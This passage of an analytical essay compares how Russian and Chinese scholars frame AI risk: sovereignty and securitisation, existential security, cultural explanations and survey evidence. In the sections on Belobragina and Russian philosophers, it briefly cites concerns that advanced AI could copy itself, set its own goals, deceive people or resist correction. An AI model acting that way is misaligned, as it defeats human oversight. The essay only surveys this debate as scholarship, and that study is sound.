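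Russian developers restrict what their models may say about politics. Fedorov, who works at the Financial University under the Russian government, wants them to reconsider these restrictions, which he presents as a way to protect Russia's information space. Presumably he reasons that a voter who gets no answer from a Russian model will ask a foreign one. If so, concern about sovereignty can be a reason to let models discuss politics more, as well as a reason to control them more.

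### Dependence as one threat among nine

Engineers and systems analysts have a broader list of worries. Masloboev and Tsygichko name nine kinds of threat from AI:

- cyberterrorism against power, transport and banking
- manipulation of public opinion
- conflicts that escalate because autonomous systems fail or someone sabotages them
- economic harm, such as unemployment, monopolies and fraud
- discrimination
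- invasion of privacy
- the gap between rich and poor countries, including the loss of sovereignty through reliance on foreign platforms
- environmental damage
- use of AI by international terrorist groups

Most of this list could have come from a European journal. Masloboev and Tsygichko warn that mass surveillance could lead to "digital totalitarianism", and they admit that measures against cyberterrorism may violate citizens' rights. Sovereignty appears only in part of the seventh item. Extinction isn't on the list. The third item comes closest to loss of control, but it is more about war between people than about machines with their own goals.

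They chose the nine threats from open literature and expert judgement and didn't rank them, so the list doesn't show which worries them most. The rest of the article suggests it is conflict between states. They describe AI as a powerful destabilising factor and predict that informational and psychological confrontation will matter more than nuclear weapons.

### Sovereignty as securitisation

Scholars disagree about how to interpret Russia's interest in sovereign AI. Ignatov and Kerimi (2025), in *Russia's securitised approach to AI sovereignty*, see it as securitisation. Ignatov works at a state academy in Moscow and Kerimi is a doctoral candidate in Munich, so the article belongs to both the Russian and the European literature.

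Securitisation theory comes from the Copenhagen School of international relations. In Ignatov and Kerimi's version, a securitisation is complete once the state has told the public that something valuable is under threat, demanded extraordinary measures to protect it, and justified breaking established rules to do so. Their example is the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when the government used the "war on terror" to justify spying on ordinary Americans and setting up secretive military tribunals.

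Ignatov and Kerimi combine this theory with a framework by Luca Belli, who defines AI sovereignty as a country's capacity "to understand, develop and regulate AI systems". Belli names eight things a country needs: control of data, control of algorithms, computing power, internet connections, reliable electricity, a population with digital skills, cybersecurity and suitable regulation. For each of these, Ignatov and Kerimi ask whether Russia has a strategy, who regulates the area, who pays for it and which companies matter. They then consider how far the state treats each area as a security matter.

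In early 2025 they found only two areas that the state had not fully securitised, algorithms and AI regulation, and they expected it to securitise those too. The law of July 2026, which includes a check for traditional values, suggests they were right about the direction.

However, their evidence doesn't always meet their own definition. Russia treats its electricity supply as a matter of national security, but that doesn't break any rules, and they acknowledge that other countries do the same. Their account of digital skills is mostly about courses and graduates, with almost nothing on security. The clearest rule-breaking they mention involves users' data. Russian companies need a court's authorisation to give this data to the security services, but independent media often report that firms such as the social network VK hand it over after a phone call. Even this fits the definition awkwardly,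 because a state that breaks its rules quietly hasn't justified doing so to the public. They show most clearly that security agencies have great influence over Russian AI policy, which is important whether or not the theory applies.

Ignatov and Kerimi study the state, so their conclusion may not apply to scholars. Pantserev meets the first condition for securitisation, since he calls the export of Western values through AI models a serious threat to any state's sovereignty. But he proposes data centres, shared training data and common standards in response, which are ordinary industrial policy. Kong Dechen and Hou Yong come closer to securitisation when they describe leaks of private data in China as a danger to ideological security.

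The article also shows how difficult it would be to carry out Pantserev's plan. Taiwan's TSMC and other foreign factories make most Russian-designed processors, so a Russian model that ran on these chips would still depend on foreign suppliers, even if it were free of foreign values. The best Russian supercomputer ranked 75th in the world. Russia's budget proposal for 2025 cut spending on civilian research by about a quarter. By the digital ministry's count, 100,000 IT specialists left the country in 2022 and only 10,000 came back.

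### "Sovereign AI" as cooperation

Mikhailovsky and Seredkina, philosophers of technology in Moscow and Perm, defend the Russian approach in *Political Philosophy of Technology and Responsible Innovation in a Multipolar World* (2025). They do so partly by criticizing responsible innovation, the European movement related to technology assessment.

Mikhailovsky and Seredkina argue that responsible innovation, which Europeans tend to present as a neutral procedure any country could adopt, assumes a liberal democracy in which independent individuals debate openly and the government listens to them. They write that society plays practically no part in Russian decisions about science and technology, so Russia can't simply adopt a procedure that depends on participation. They add that public consultation can also go wrong in Europe, where it may make it look as if the public consented to decisions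 officials had already made.

They would replace the single model with a "multipolar architecture of responsibility". Countries would agree on a few minimal principles and interpret responsibility through their own traditions. China would draw on harmony and virtue, and Russia on the collective good, cultural identity and technological sovereignty.

They are right about where responsible innovation came from, and some European scholars share their doubts. They also note that the EU's current research programme has almost stopped using the term. But their argument from Russian practice doesn't work. If people have no say in decisions about technology, it may be because they value the collective good over debate, or because nobody lets them take part. Finding out which would require asking Russians what they want.

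Mikhailovsky and Seredkina use "sovereign AI" to mean AI that a country can build and run with little outside help and that follows national values. They contrast it with "hegemonic AI", in which a few American and Chinese companies set the standards for everyone. They credit Jensen Huang, the head of the American chip company Nvidia, with making the idea of sovereign AI prominent. Since 2023 he has told governments that every country should produce its own intelligence. Nvidia sells the chips that such projects need, so he has a commercial interest in giving this advice.

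A group at Peking University led by Gu Chao compared four models of sovereign AI, using Chinese chatbots in its analysis. Mikhailovsky and Seredkina asked ChatGPT to make the same comparison. They particularly dislike the claim that sovereign AI in Russia is just state control.

| Country | Central control (Gu's group) | Cooperation (Gu's group) | Central control (ChatGPT) | Cooperation (ChatGPT) |
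|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | High | High | Very high | Moderate |
| Russia | High | Low | Moderate | Low |

"Cooperation" here means cooperation between the state, companies and researchers. Mikhailovsky and Seredkina conclude that Chinese chatbots describe China too favorably. One answer from ChatGPT is weak evidence for this, since a chatbot may well answer differently the next time. Cooperation in Russia was low in both comparisons, and this is the point they most want to dispute.

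### The Russian AI Ethics Code

Their counterexample is the Russian AI Ethics Code of 2021, published by the AI Alliance, a group of the country's leading technology companies. Officials from the Bank of Russia and other agencies helped write it, along with academics from the Higher School of Economics and the Academy of Sciences' Institute of Philosophy, and companies such as Sber and Yandex. Each signatory must appoint an ethics officer, which is meant to keep these groups in contact.

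The Code says that AI systems have no legal status or moral autonomy and that people are responsible for everything the systems do. Under the Code, developers should assess risks throughout a system's life and take precautions against harm. Anyone whose use of AI could significantly affect society or the state should first get a scientific forecast of the consequences, including changes in the nation's values and culture. The Code also calls for respecting different peoples' languages and traditions and preserving national identity.

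A European company could agree to most of the Code, apart from the passages on identity and culture. The Code therefore doesn't support the idea that Russian scholars and companies care only about sovereignty.

The Code is weaker evidence of cooperation. One voluntary document can't show how decisions usually happen, and Mikhailovsky and Seredkina list state bodies, universities and large companies but no independent citizens' groups. They concede that the ethical part of the Code is "largely declarative". They also describe ethics in Russia as a barrier against foreign standards and a way to legitimise the government's reforms, which is close to what critics of sovereign AI would say. Their evidence supports the narrower conclusion that the Russian state consults experts and industry more than Gu's group supposed.

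### Sovereignty as influence abroad

Asmolov is more suspicious in *The rise of AI sovereignty* (2026), and identifies three ways the Russian president describes AI in public statements: as a tool for power and domination, as a Western cultural threat, and as a guarantee that the state will run efficiently. All three treat AI as a matter of security and survival instead of ethics or rights. Asmolov sees this as an extension of how states thought about nuclear weapons in the Cold War. Ignatov and Kerimi quote a 2023 speech that fits this description well, in which Putin compared the danger AI might pose to humanity with that of nuclear technology.

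Asmolov argues that this language also has an effect abroad through what Soviet strategists called "reflexive control", which means shaping how opponents see a situation so that they choose, apparently for their own reasons, to do what suits you. A government that comes to see AI as a question of national survival will probably prefer rules that put states in charge and human rights second, and Russia would benefit from those rules without having to ask for them.

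Speeches are good evidence of how the Kremlin describes AI, but not that it has persuaded anyone else. Governments have many other reasons to want sovereign AI. Huang recommends it, and European scholars worry about American cloud companies. Kazakhstan built its model on Llama and took an interest in a Turkic alternative, and Moscow would have chosen neither. Demonstrating reflexive control would require tracing a particular policy back to Russian arguments.

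Asmolov accepts that poorer countries have legitimate concerns about dependence and wants to distinguish these from authoritarian influence. That aim is useful, but the arguments for both often look the same. Pantserev, for example, cites critics of colonialism to support a Russian-led bloc, but his motive doesn't make their criticism less sound.

### Older than AI

Talk of sovereignty was well established in Russia before language models became popular. For *Constructing Digital Sovereignty in Russian and Chinese Media* (2025), Popova, Ustyuzhantseva and Gao collected articles that used phrases such as "digital sovereignty" and grouped the articles' keywords with text-analysis software.

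| | Russian media | Chinese media |
|---|---|---|
| Texts | 1,864 | 1,033 |
| Source | Integrum, a media archive | Manual search of Baidu |
| Period | 2011 to June 2021 | 2012 to 2021 |
| Main emphasis | Security, state control, protection from foreign technology | Technology, trade, global competition |
| Often in the articles | Lawmakers, American technology companies | Companies, universities |
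| Place of AI | Absent from the 100 leading technology terms | Among the three leading technology terms |

In the Russian articles, digital sovereignty mostly meant blocking websites and social networks, protecting the Russian part of the internet and replacing imported software. The newer technologies discussed included bitcoin and blockchain. Russian authors who now write about sovereign AI have therefore applied a familiar argument about search engines and operating systems to language models. This may be why Pantserev needs so little evidence to make the threat seem plausible to his readers.

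The study, by researchers at Tomsk State University, also gives reason not to treat Russia and China as one case. Chinese articles presented sovereignty largely as a way to win markets, whereas Russian ones used far more language about war and attacks. The data end before the invasion of Ukraine, the sanctions and ChatGPT, so the contrast may have changed since. The Russian sample came from an archive and the Chinese one from a manual search that left out reprints, so the Russian figures may give more weight to stories that many outlets repeated. The articles are also journalism, so they show the climate in which scholars write but not what scholars think.

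### What "existential" means in Russian

Russian philosophers have written about existential risk for some years, but they often mean something other than extinction. In *Existential Security in Technogenic Culture*, Baeva (2025) defines existential security in two senses. In the broad sense, it is freedom from threats to humanity's survival, liberty and identity. In the narrow sense, it is a person's protection from influences that distort their deepest values, such as propaganda for self-destructive behaviour.

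Baeva, who works in Astrakhan, knows the English-language literature well. She reproduces Toby Ord's estimates of existential risks and discusses Nick Bostrom's fears about superintelligence. She also discusses his warning that the search for safety could lead to worldwide surveillance, and asks whether security or individual rights should come first.

But most of the Russian authors she reviews write about technology's effects on people short of extinction. One studies genetic design, implants and cloning as threats to human individuality. Others write about online addiction and escapism, or about online communication that deepens mass fears and leaves people without a sense of meaning. These concerns are closer to Grunwald's gradual disruptions than to the risk of a machine that nobody can switch off.

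The meaning of "existential security" changed again after 2022. Baeva reports that until then, Russian researchers linked it mainly with technology. Since the invasion of Ukraine, they have used the phrase more often for military and political threats. Her own article shows the change. She discusses uncontrolled AI, but also says that the "collective West" has set out to destroy the Russian state and its values, and calls this the existential challenge facing Russia today. That passage has little to do with AI and is much closer to securitisation than anything in Pantserev.

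A search of Russian journals for "existential threat" returns articles about NATO, terrorism and national identity as well as AI. The search terms need to include AI, and someone then has to read the results to see whose existence each author considers threatened.

Baeva describes Russian theory on the subject as still taking shape, and compares the number of search results for "existential security" in English and Russian. Between October 2022 and April 2024, the English results rose 26%, from 25.9 million to 32.6 million, while the Russian results rose 78%, from 461,000 to 821,000. The English total was still about 40 times as large. Search engines' totals are rough estimates, and these include news as well as scholarship, and every meaning of the phrase. They support her impression that the Russian literature is small, but they don't measure its size.

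### Digital humanism and superintelligence

Belobragina, a postgraduate student in Moscow, writes about existential risk in the sense common among English-speaking researchers. She takes from Bostrom the dangers that an advanced AI could copy itself many times, improve suddenly, start to set its own goals, or think in ways that people can't predict. She takes a possible remedy from Stuart Russell, which is to build machines whose only aim is to satisfy human preferences, but which start out uncertain what those preferences are and learn about them by watching what people do. She also reports the view of Jeff Hawkins, a neuroscientist and engineer, that fears of losing control in the near future are unfounded because no machine can surpass people at everything.

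Belobragina herself proposes basing AI ethics on "digital humanism", a European idea. Its supporters set it out in the Vienna Manifesto of 2019, in which they call for public debate about the rules for algorithms, hold developers responsible for what they build, and oppose leaving decisions that affect people's rights entirely to machines. Belobragina would add "axiological" training, in which researchers find out what people today value and build the results into AI systems.

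The proposal doesn't quite address the dangers Belobragina describes. A rule that a person must make the final decision helps when the machine is a tool that waits for instructions, but it does little about a system that copies itself and sets its own goals, unless someone can also enforce the rule on it. Belobragina admits that digital humanism offers no clear set of tools.

Belobragina agrees with digital humanists that there is a basic difference between human action and a computer's imitation of it, but she also thinks that AI ethics should allow for something like free will in machines. She cites the philosopher A. V. Razin, who suggested in 2019 that a humanlike AI would need some indeterminacy and some counterpart to moral feelings. She considers it obvious that nobody can prevent the technological singularity, the point at which technology transforms society and humanity itself, but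 she hopes that people will keep AI under control.

Other Russian philosophers in her review question the idea that people and machines are in a contest. Yu. V. Nazarova and A. Yu. Kashirin trace the danger to transhumanism, the movement to improve human beings through technology. It values both technical progress and global safety, and they argue that the conflict between these values creates existential risks, including superintelligence. V. I. Ignatyev expects AI and brain technology to produce new kinds of social actor and eventually a society without human beings. M. A. Shatkin imagines a "swarm" society in which generative AI connects people's minds. In such a future, humanity might disappear without a takeover because people had become something else. Whether that would be a catastrophe depends on what one wants to preserve, which the usual surveys about extinction don't cover.

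These authors' concern about extinction doesn't depend on the argument about sovereignty, because a superintelligent system trained in Moscow on Russian texts would be just as hard to control as one from California. This small literature is therefore easier to connect with research abroad than the work on national values is. Its weakness is its limited contact with engineering. Belobragina summarises books and essays but not the experiments that test whether models deceive people or resist correction.

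### Warnings from abroad and independent groups

Some Russian work reports on the debate elsewhere. *Scientists for the Safety of Artificial Intelligence*, by Sokolova of the Academy of Sciences' institute for the study of the United States and Canada, describes the warnings of Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, and Yann LeCun's opposition to them. It focuses particularly on competition between American AI companies and on researchers who have to oppose those companies to tell the public about the risks.

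This gives Russian readers access to the main arguments about long-term risk, but it doesn't show that Russian scientists agree with Hinton. It could even support the case for sovereignty, since readers may conclude that they should avoid American models because American companies are reckless.

Outside the universities, Alexey Turchin has written about global catastrophes for more than fifteen years, partly in English, and publishes newsletters on the subject. The Monoid group in Moscow also works on AI safety. A search of academic journals would miss most such writing, as it misses much English-language work on loss of control.

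### A count that nobody has made

No systematic count of AI risks in Russian-language journals seems to exist, so the claim that sovereignty dominates Russian writing on AI risk rests on reading a limited number of texts. Fedorov's references include two reviews of Russian scholarship, one by Volodenkov and Fedorchenko on sovereignty in digital political communication and one by Fedorov on the digitalisation of politics. Judging by their titles, both focus on politics, so even a careful count in either would miss engineers, doctors and most philosophers.

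Conclusions about what Russian researchers take seriously depend heavily on which texts are chosen. A search for "technological sovereignty" will find Pantserev, while a search for "existential risk" will find Belobragina. Masloboev and Tsygichko would count under privacy, discrimination, unemployment, war and sovereignty. Official priorities may also affect what scholars publish, because an author may have a better chance of funding if a paper on hospital software mentions technological sovereignty, even though the paper is not about sovereignty.

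A useful count would draw a random sample from all Russian articles on AI in a given year, instead of searching for a particular risk. Two readers could then record the main danger in each article, whom it threatens and whether the author offers any evidence for it. A few hundred articles would be enough to show whether sovereignty is the most common concern or only stands out to foreign readers because it is less common in their own journals.

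## How to judge explanations for the differences

Even a perfect count of Russian articles would show only what Russian scholars write about. It couldn't explain why they write more about threats to sovereignty than about extinction, if they do. The five main explanations for differences like this are culture, state pressure, a country's place in the technology race, the disciplines that dominate its literature, and the advantage a speaker gains by stressing one danger over another.

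All five explanations sound plausible to someone who already knows the result. A fairer test is to work out what each would have predicted beforehand and which result would count against it. Much of the evidence comes from surveys of the public. This is a drawback because scholars share a culture with their neighbours but read different things and work for different employers.

### Culture and philosophy

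The cultural explanation is that scholars learn from their tradition what a good society looks like and whom to trust, and that these beliefs affect what seems dangerous to them. Fung and Etienne (2022) make this case for China and the EU in *Confucius, cyberpunk and Mr. Science* by comparing the AI guidelines of two official expert groups. They argue that similar words in the two sets of guidelines are based on different ideas.

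Fung and Etienne trace the Chinese guidelines to a Confucian belief in virtuous government and social harmony. These guidelines mostly promote good conduct, appeal to self-discipline and are written on the assumption that people trust the state to guide technology well. They trace the European guidelines, which consist mostly of prohibitions, to the Enlightenment's concern with protecting individuals from those in power. They also see the influence of cyberpunk, science fiction in which powerful companies turn technology against ordinary people. "Mr. Science" in the paper's title stands for the scientific culture that both sides share.

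If Chinese scholars thought the same way, they should worry less than Europeans about privacy, prefer moral guidance to binding law, and trust the government. The evidence counts against the first two predictions. Privacy was the most common issue in Zhu's count and one of the top two in both of Jiang's collections, and Zhu found more support for new laws than for new ethical principles. The third prediction fits better, since the articles rarely criticise the government, but censorship would also make such criticism rare.

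The mismatch is less surprising given that Fung and Etienne compared two documents. Lan Xue chaired the committee that produced the Chinese guidelines, and a committee that works for a government is unlikely to recommend distrusting it. Fung and Etienne's contrast may describe the documents well but still be a poor guide to what professors write.

A cultural account must also explain why scholars who share a tradition disagree. Peng Guoxiang and Wu Genyou both start from Confucian ideas, but Peng wants people to be open to friendship with a conscious AI, while Wu distinguishes firmly between humans and machines. American safety and ethics researchers disagree just as sharply. Culture might still influence which concepts scholars use in these debates, so that Chinese philosophers argue about harmony and Americans about rights. That claim is easier to believe, but it doesn't predict which risks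 a particular scholar will stress.

Writers in different countries also borrow heavily from one another. In *Online public discourse on artificial intelligence and ethics in China*, Mao and Shi-Kupfer (2021) recorded the foreign sources cited in Chinese writing on the social network WeChat. Of these writers, 30.1% cited American sources, 8.4% European ones and 28.9% both, or about two-thirds in total if the groups don't overlap. They often cited Nick Bostrom's book on superintelligence, the EU's ethics guidelines and, for their general theories, philosophers such as Immanuel Kant.

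### Testing culture with surveys

In the largest relevant survey, *Fears about Artificial Intelligence across 20 countries and six domains of application*, Dong, Conway and colleagues (2026) asked 500 people in each country how afraid they were of AI working as a doctor, judge, manager, care worker, religious worker or journalist. On a scale from 0 to 100, average fear was above 64 in India, Saudi Arabia and the United States, and below 53 in Turkey, Japan and China.

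These differences are too large to be due to chance. Dong and colleagues created 20 artificial countries by drawing answers at random from the whole sample. The variance between the artificial countries' averages ranged from 1.0 to 4.2, depending on the occupation, compared with 13.2 to 37.1 for the real countries.

Fear was as low in Turkey, which has no Confucian tradition, as in China and Japan, so a trusting Confucian culture can't fully explain low fear. Fear was high in India, Saudi Arabia and the United States, which have very different philosophies and religions. Dong and colleagues also compared fear with standard scores for national culture, such as individualism and acceptance of unequal power, and with religiosity, national income and the rule of law. They found no significant correlations for any of the six occupations.

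That result counts against a strong effect of culture but doesn't rule out a moderate one. With only 20 countries, a correlation must reach about 0.44 to pass the usual 5% test. The scores are also crude, since each reduces a whole country to a single number.

Dong and colleagues prefer a psychological explanation. They asked which of eight traits, such as warmth and fairness, each job requires, and how far AI could ever have them. People were less afraid where AI seemed to meet more of the requirements, and this accounted for about 40% of the variation in average fear across countries and occupations. But the pattern was reversed in China, Japan and Turkey, the three least fearful countries. As the researchers say, a few exceptions among 20 countries could be due to chance. Even so, their model doesn't explain why fear is low in China, which is the most important question for comparing China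 with the West.

A smaller survey, *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024), asked 60 people from China and 52 from Germany about what AI might do within ten years. Each person rated a random 15 of 71 statements on how likely, risky, beneficial and desirable the development was. The averages below are on a scale from −100 to +100.

| | China | Germany | Statistically significant? |
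|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 11.9 | 22.2 | No |
| Personal risk | 3.5 | 18.4 | Yes |
| Benefit | 21.5 | 7.1 | Yes |
| Overall value | 19.7 | −11.9 | Yes |

The Chinese participants were clearly more positive, but they also gave risk more weight relative to benefit than the Germans did. Brauner and colleagues calculated how much risk and benefit contributed to the overall value of a development. The two counted about equally for the Chinese participants, while benefit counted about twice as much as risk for the Germans.

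One statement was about AI that humans can no longer control. The Germans gave it a risk score of 70.4 and the Chinese 6.7. This gap is weaker evidence of a cultural difference than it looks, because each person saw only 15 statements, so only about a dozen people in each country judged any one of them. The Germans also gave AI that increases social justice a risk score of 83.3, higher than their score for losing control, which suggests that individual scores are very noisy. In Jiang's articles, by contrast, Chinese scholars discussed uncontrollability more than Europeans did.

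The samples are another problem. The researchers recruited people through their own social networks, and a Chinese graduate passed the survey to friends, colleagues and relatives. Of the 60 Chinese participants, 41 were women and 22 had a master's degree or doctorate. Of the 52 Germans, 21 were women and five had one of those degrees. According to a larger survey that Brauner and colleagues cite, men and more educated people tend to view AI more favourably, so these imbalances may partly cancel out. The groups didn't differ significantly on a standard questionnaire about general attitudes to AI.

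Brauner and colleagues acknowledge that they used country as a stand-in for culture, so their study can't separate the effect of Confucianism from that of other differences between China and Germany, such as media coverage. They suggest that trust in government may explain some of the gap, because earlier studies linked such trust to positive views of AI. But they measured only trust between individuals, which was almost identical in the two groups.

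### State agendas, funding and censorship

States can influence scholarship by funding some subjects, punishing work on others, and deciding which departments exist. If this explains the differences, scholars' topics should follow official documents, and subjects that embarrass the government should be rare in the country's journals but common where the government has less control.

Some of this fits China well. Schools of Marxism and Party schools employ many of the people who write about ideological security. Zhu found few domestic scandals and very little about government-run AI. In discussing why, Zhu quotes Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University, who wrote that neither the government nor the public much welcomes intellectuals who criticise society's problems. Censors later suppressed Lao's article. This is one scholar's testimony, and Lao blames public opinion as well as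 the state.

The timing fits less well with the idea that governments determine which AI risks scholars take seriously. Huang Tiejun wrote about superhuman machines years before China's regulators discussed losing control of AI. Chinese lawyers kept proposing an AI law after the State Council dropped one from its plans. A government can make a subject easier or harder to write about without choosing every scholar's concerns.

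Funding matters in democracies too. Donors connected to effective altruism pay for much of the English-language research on extinction, and the EU's AI Act has given European lawyers a lot to write about. Anyone who attributes Chinese priorities to funding should also consider how funding affects American and European ones.

### What elite Chinese students fear

A survey of students gives some idea of what educated people in China worry about when they aren't writing for a journal. In April 2024, two researchers affiliated with Peking University surveyed students at the country's two most prestigious universities, 518 at Peking and 510 at Tsinghua. The students ranked a list of AI risks. Surveillance received the most first-place votes, 26.6%, followed by existential risk and misinformation. Surveillance also came first when the researchers combined all the rankings.

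It is tempting to conclude that Chinese scholars share this worry and can't publish it. The two kinds of evidence aren't like for like, however:

- The students answered a questionnaire, while scholars sign their articles and need an editor's approval.
- The students chose from a list that included surveillance. Scholars had to raise the subject themselves.
- "Surveillance" could mean cameras run by the police, an employer or a technology company. Zhu's authors did discuss surveillance, under the heading of privacy. What they mostly left out was the government's own systems.
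- Zhu's articles date from 2020 or earlier, before ChatGPT.
- Students at two elite universities may not share their professors' views, let alone those of professors elsewhere.

The researchers recruited students through online platforms open only to each university's students and paid them through their WeChat accounts. Some students may therefore have doubted that their answers were anonymous, in which case the survey would understate concern about the state. The survey's result is a good reason to suspect that the journals understate this concern too, but it can't show by how much.

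Eighty per cent of the same students thought AI would do more good than harm, and 85% wanted the government to regulate it. Their answers about extinction depended on the question. They ranked existential risk high among the dangers of AI, but when they ranked possible causes of human extinction, they put misaligned AI last, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. Respondents to an American poll with a nearly identical question also put AI last. Citing only one of these results could make Chinese students look either worried about extinction or indifferent to it.

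### A country's place in the technology race

Researchers near the most advanced AI companies see new abilities early and may know the people building the systems, so they have more reason to think about extremely capable AI. Researchers in countries that buy their AI abroad have more reason to fear dependence on foreign suppliers. If this explanation is right, concern about extinction should be more common in the countries that lead in AI, and a country's research should shift from sovereignty toward extinction as its companies catch up.

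Some evidence fits the idea that a country's position in the AI race shapes which risks its academics take seriously. Russian developers are behind, and Russian political scientists write about dependence on American models. Europeans also worry about American suppliers. Chinese researchers have published more frontier safety papers as Chinese models have improved. But the Chinese government also became more interested in AI safety in those years, and Western research on the subject grew, so the timing doesn't show that China's position in the race caused the increase.

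Public opinion gives the theory little support. In a Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, reported by IT-Online, worry about AI was most common in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece. Of these, only the United States leads the world in AI. Dong and colleagues compared fear of AI with an index of each country's AI investment, innovation and use, and found no significant correlation.

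Interviews with researchers are more relevant. According to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), people familiar with Chinese AI research reported widespread doubt about an intelligence explosion. A Chinese professor said the country's AI companies "just want to use AI to make some money." Several Europeans, particularly from Germany and the United Kingdom, described similar doubts, and a doctoral student contrasted them with Silicon Valley's "completely different mindset."

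That is hard to explain by culture, because the British share more language and philosophy with Americans than with the Chinese. It suggests that distance from a few companies in California might matter more than nationality. But the evidence is thin. The paper calls its international comparison speculative, and some interviewees were describing other people's opinions. Britain also has Google DeepMind and a long tradition of academic research on human extinction.

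A better test would compare researchers inside one country. If closeness to frontier companies matters, computer scientists in San Francisco should worry about different risks than their counterparts in Ohio do, even if they have the same training and government.

### Discipline and career incentives

Contract lawyers look for who is liable, computer scientists look for ways a system can fail, and international relations scholars look for shifts in power. Editors and hiring committees reward people who answer their own field's questions. If academic discipline explains the national differences, lawyers in Shanghai and Paris should agree with each other about which AI risks are serious more than either group agrees with engineers in its own city.

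A reader who compares Zhu's review with the best-known Western warnings about extinction may mistake a difference between professions for one between countries. Almost all the authors in the review were social scientists or philosophers, whereas many of those warnings come from computer scientists. Chinese computer scientists who speak publicly about AI sound much more like their Western colleagues. Zhu also found that male and female authors stressed the same three issues, and suggests from this that a scholar's concerns may depend on discipline.

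Jiang's results give less support to the idea that discipline explains the differences. Social scientists and scientists raised broadly similar issues in both regions, which would be unlikely if discipline had a strong effect. The solutions they proposed fit the idea better, since scientists in both regions were more interested in technical fixes. However, every article in the collection matched a search for ethics or morality. Engineers who write about ethics have already taken up ethicists' questions, so the collection probably understates how much engineers and social scientists differ.

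Career incentives can also make national literatures in the same field differ. Zhu describes a reform of research assessment in China that encourages scholars to publish in good Chinese journals and make their work more relevant to the country. A law professor who once needed an article in an international journal may now gain more from one about a Chinese court case. The professor's publications would then look more focused on China, even though neither the professor's beliefs nor the censors' rules had changed.

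Discipline is therefore often the easiest of the five explanations to check, so it makes sense to start there. But it is rarely a complete explanation, because governments and donors help decide how many people work in each field. For example, China's large literature on ideological security reflects the number of scholars in schools of Marxism, which depends on the Party.

### Risk language as strategy

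The last explanation is that claims about risk are moves in a competition. Dong Ting makes this case in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (2025), an essay first published in *China Daily* and republished by a Tsinghua University research centre. Dong argues that each power defines AI risk to its own advantage. In Dong's view, American talk of existential risk from frontier models makes American companies look like both the source of the danger and essential partners in controlling it. European talk of ethics and trustworthy AI extends the EU's expertise in regulation, and China's claim that AI safety is a "global public good" challenges Western dominance.

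Dong Ting also applies the argument to companies and professions. OpenAI stresses alignment with human goals, where its research is strong, while philosophers warn of moral hazards and economists warn of upheaval in the labour market. Dong Ting attributes these differences to uncertainty. A nuclear weapon's blast and fallout are measurable, but nobody can prove that unemployment, discrimination or a takeover by superintelligence is the greatest danger from AI, so people can choose the danger that suits them.

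This explanation fits official slogans well, and also the name of the China AI Safety and Development Association, which puts safety first only in English. Asmolov makes a similar argument about Russia's language of AI sovereignty.

National or commercial interests explain less well why some scientists give warnings that go against their own side's interests. The essay opens with Geoffrey Hinton telling a Shanghai audience in July 2025 that AI might soon surpass humanity and threaten its survival. Hinton has given much the same talk since leaving Google in 2023, and it is hard to see which country or company gains from it. Andrew Yao's warning that people could be "eliminated" does not fit well with the Chinese government's promotion of AI as a source of growth. The company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* are a similar case in the United States.

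A good test case is a warning whose speaker would lose money, a job or official favour if people acted on it. Some warnings only appear to involve such a sacrifice. Huang Tiejun signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause, but a pause would have set back OpenAI more than a Chinese laboratory that was behind it.

Almost any public statement brings its author some benefit, so if every benefit counts, no warning could count against the theory. Its defenders could reply, for example, that Hinton gains fame and Yao gains standing abroad. The same suspicion would apply to Dong Ting, whose conclusion that the world needs several competing models of governance suits China's position, though that doesn't make it wrong. Dong also writes that real safeguards remain necessary however people define the risks.

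### When different explanations predict the same thing

Chinese scholars' emphasis on security, if better measurement confirms it, fits at least four of the five explanations. Confucian thought values social order, the Party rewards work on state security, schools of Marxism specialise in it, and the language of security helps China defend its own rules abroad. The European interest in transparency is no easier to trace to one cause, since it could come from liberal philosophy, the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, the large number of lawyers, or Europe's position as a region that mostly regulates AI developed elsewhere.

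Jiang's thesis gives a different cause for each result. It attributes the Chinese emphasis on security to Confucianism, the preference for legislation to trust in government, the growing interest in technical solutions to competition between countries, and the rarity of the phrase "human rights" to political sensitivity. It also suggests that Chinese scientists' calls for international cooperation may come from American limits on chip exports. Each of these explanations may be true, but choosing them after seeing the results doesn't test them.

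In the background chapter, Jiang reasons that Chinese academics have little power over AI policy, so articles may discuss the role of scholars less, but that academics may instead respond by discussing their role more. Jiang then found that discussion of scholars had increased and took this as a sign of their growing importance, though a decrease would have fitted the chapter's reasoning equally well.

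### Comparisons that would separate them

The most useful comparisons vary one or two possible causes and keep the others as constant as possible. The table shows roughly what each explanation predicts in four cases.

| Comparison | Culture | State | Race | Discipline | Strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same authors' papers in Chinese and English | Same | Sensitive topics missing in Chinese | Same | Same | Emphasis changes with audience |
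| One field in mainland China and in Taiwan | Similar | Different | Different | Similar | Different |
| Lawyers and engineers in one country | Similar | Similar | Similar | Different | Different |
| One country before and after its AI companies catch up | Same | Depends on policy | Different | Same | Different |

The best place to start is probably with papers that the same researcher has published in two languages. If a researcher discusses state surveillance in English papers but not in Chinese ones, culture and discipline are poor explanations for the difference, because the researcher's upbringing, training and employer are the same in both cases.

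Scholars everywhere adjust to their readers, however, so the study needs a comparison group. Suppose Chinese authors mention government surveillance in 4% of their Chinese papers and 16% of their English ones, while German authors mention it in 10% of their German papers and 15% of their English ones. Ordinary adjustment might then account for about five of the 12 percentage points separating the Chinese authors' Chinese and English papers. The other seven would be a rough estimate of the effect of politics. That estimate could be too low, because Chinese officials can read English papers too, so Chinese authors may also hold back in those.

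That study would still have to distinguish censorship from strategy. Censorship mostly removes topics from the Chinese papers, while strategy should also add flattering topics to the English papers, such as China's contribution to global safety. Interviews with editors about what they reject would help too.

Comparing Taiwan with mainland China can help separate the influence of culture from that of the political system, because the two share a language and much of their cultural heritage, but Taiwan is a democracy. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries, including China and Taiwan, about military AI. Researchers could make the same comparison using journal articles. Culture would look more important if Taiwanese lawyers wrote about the same risks as mainland lawyers, and the political system would look more important if they wrote about the same risks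 as European ones. However, Taiwan also makes many of the world's most advanced chips and lives under a military threat from China, and either could affect what its scholars fear.

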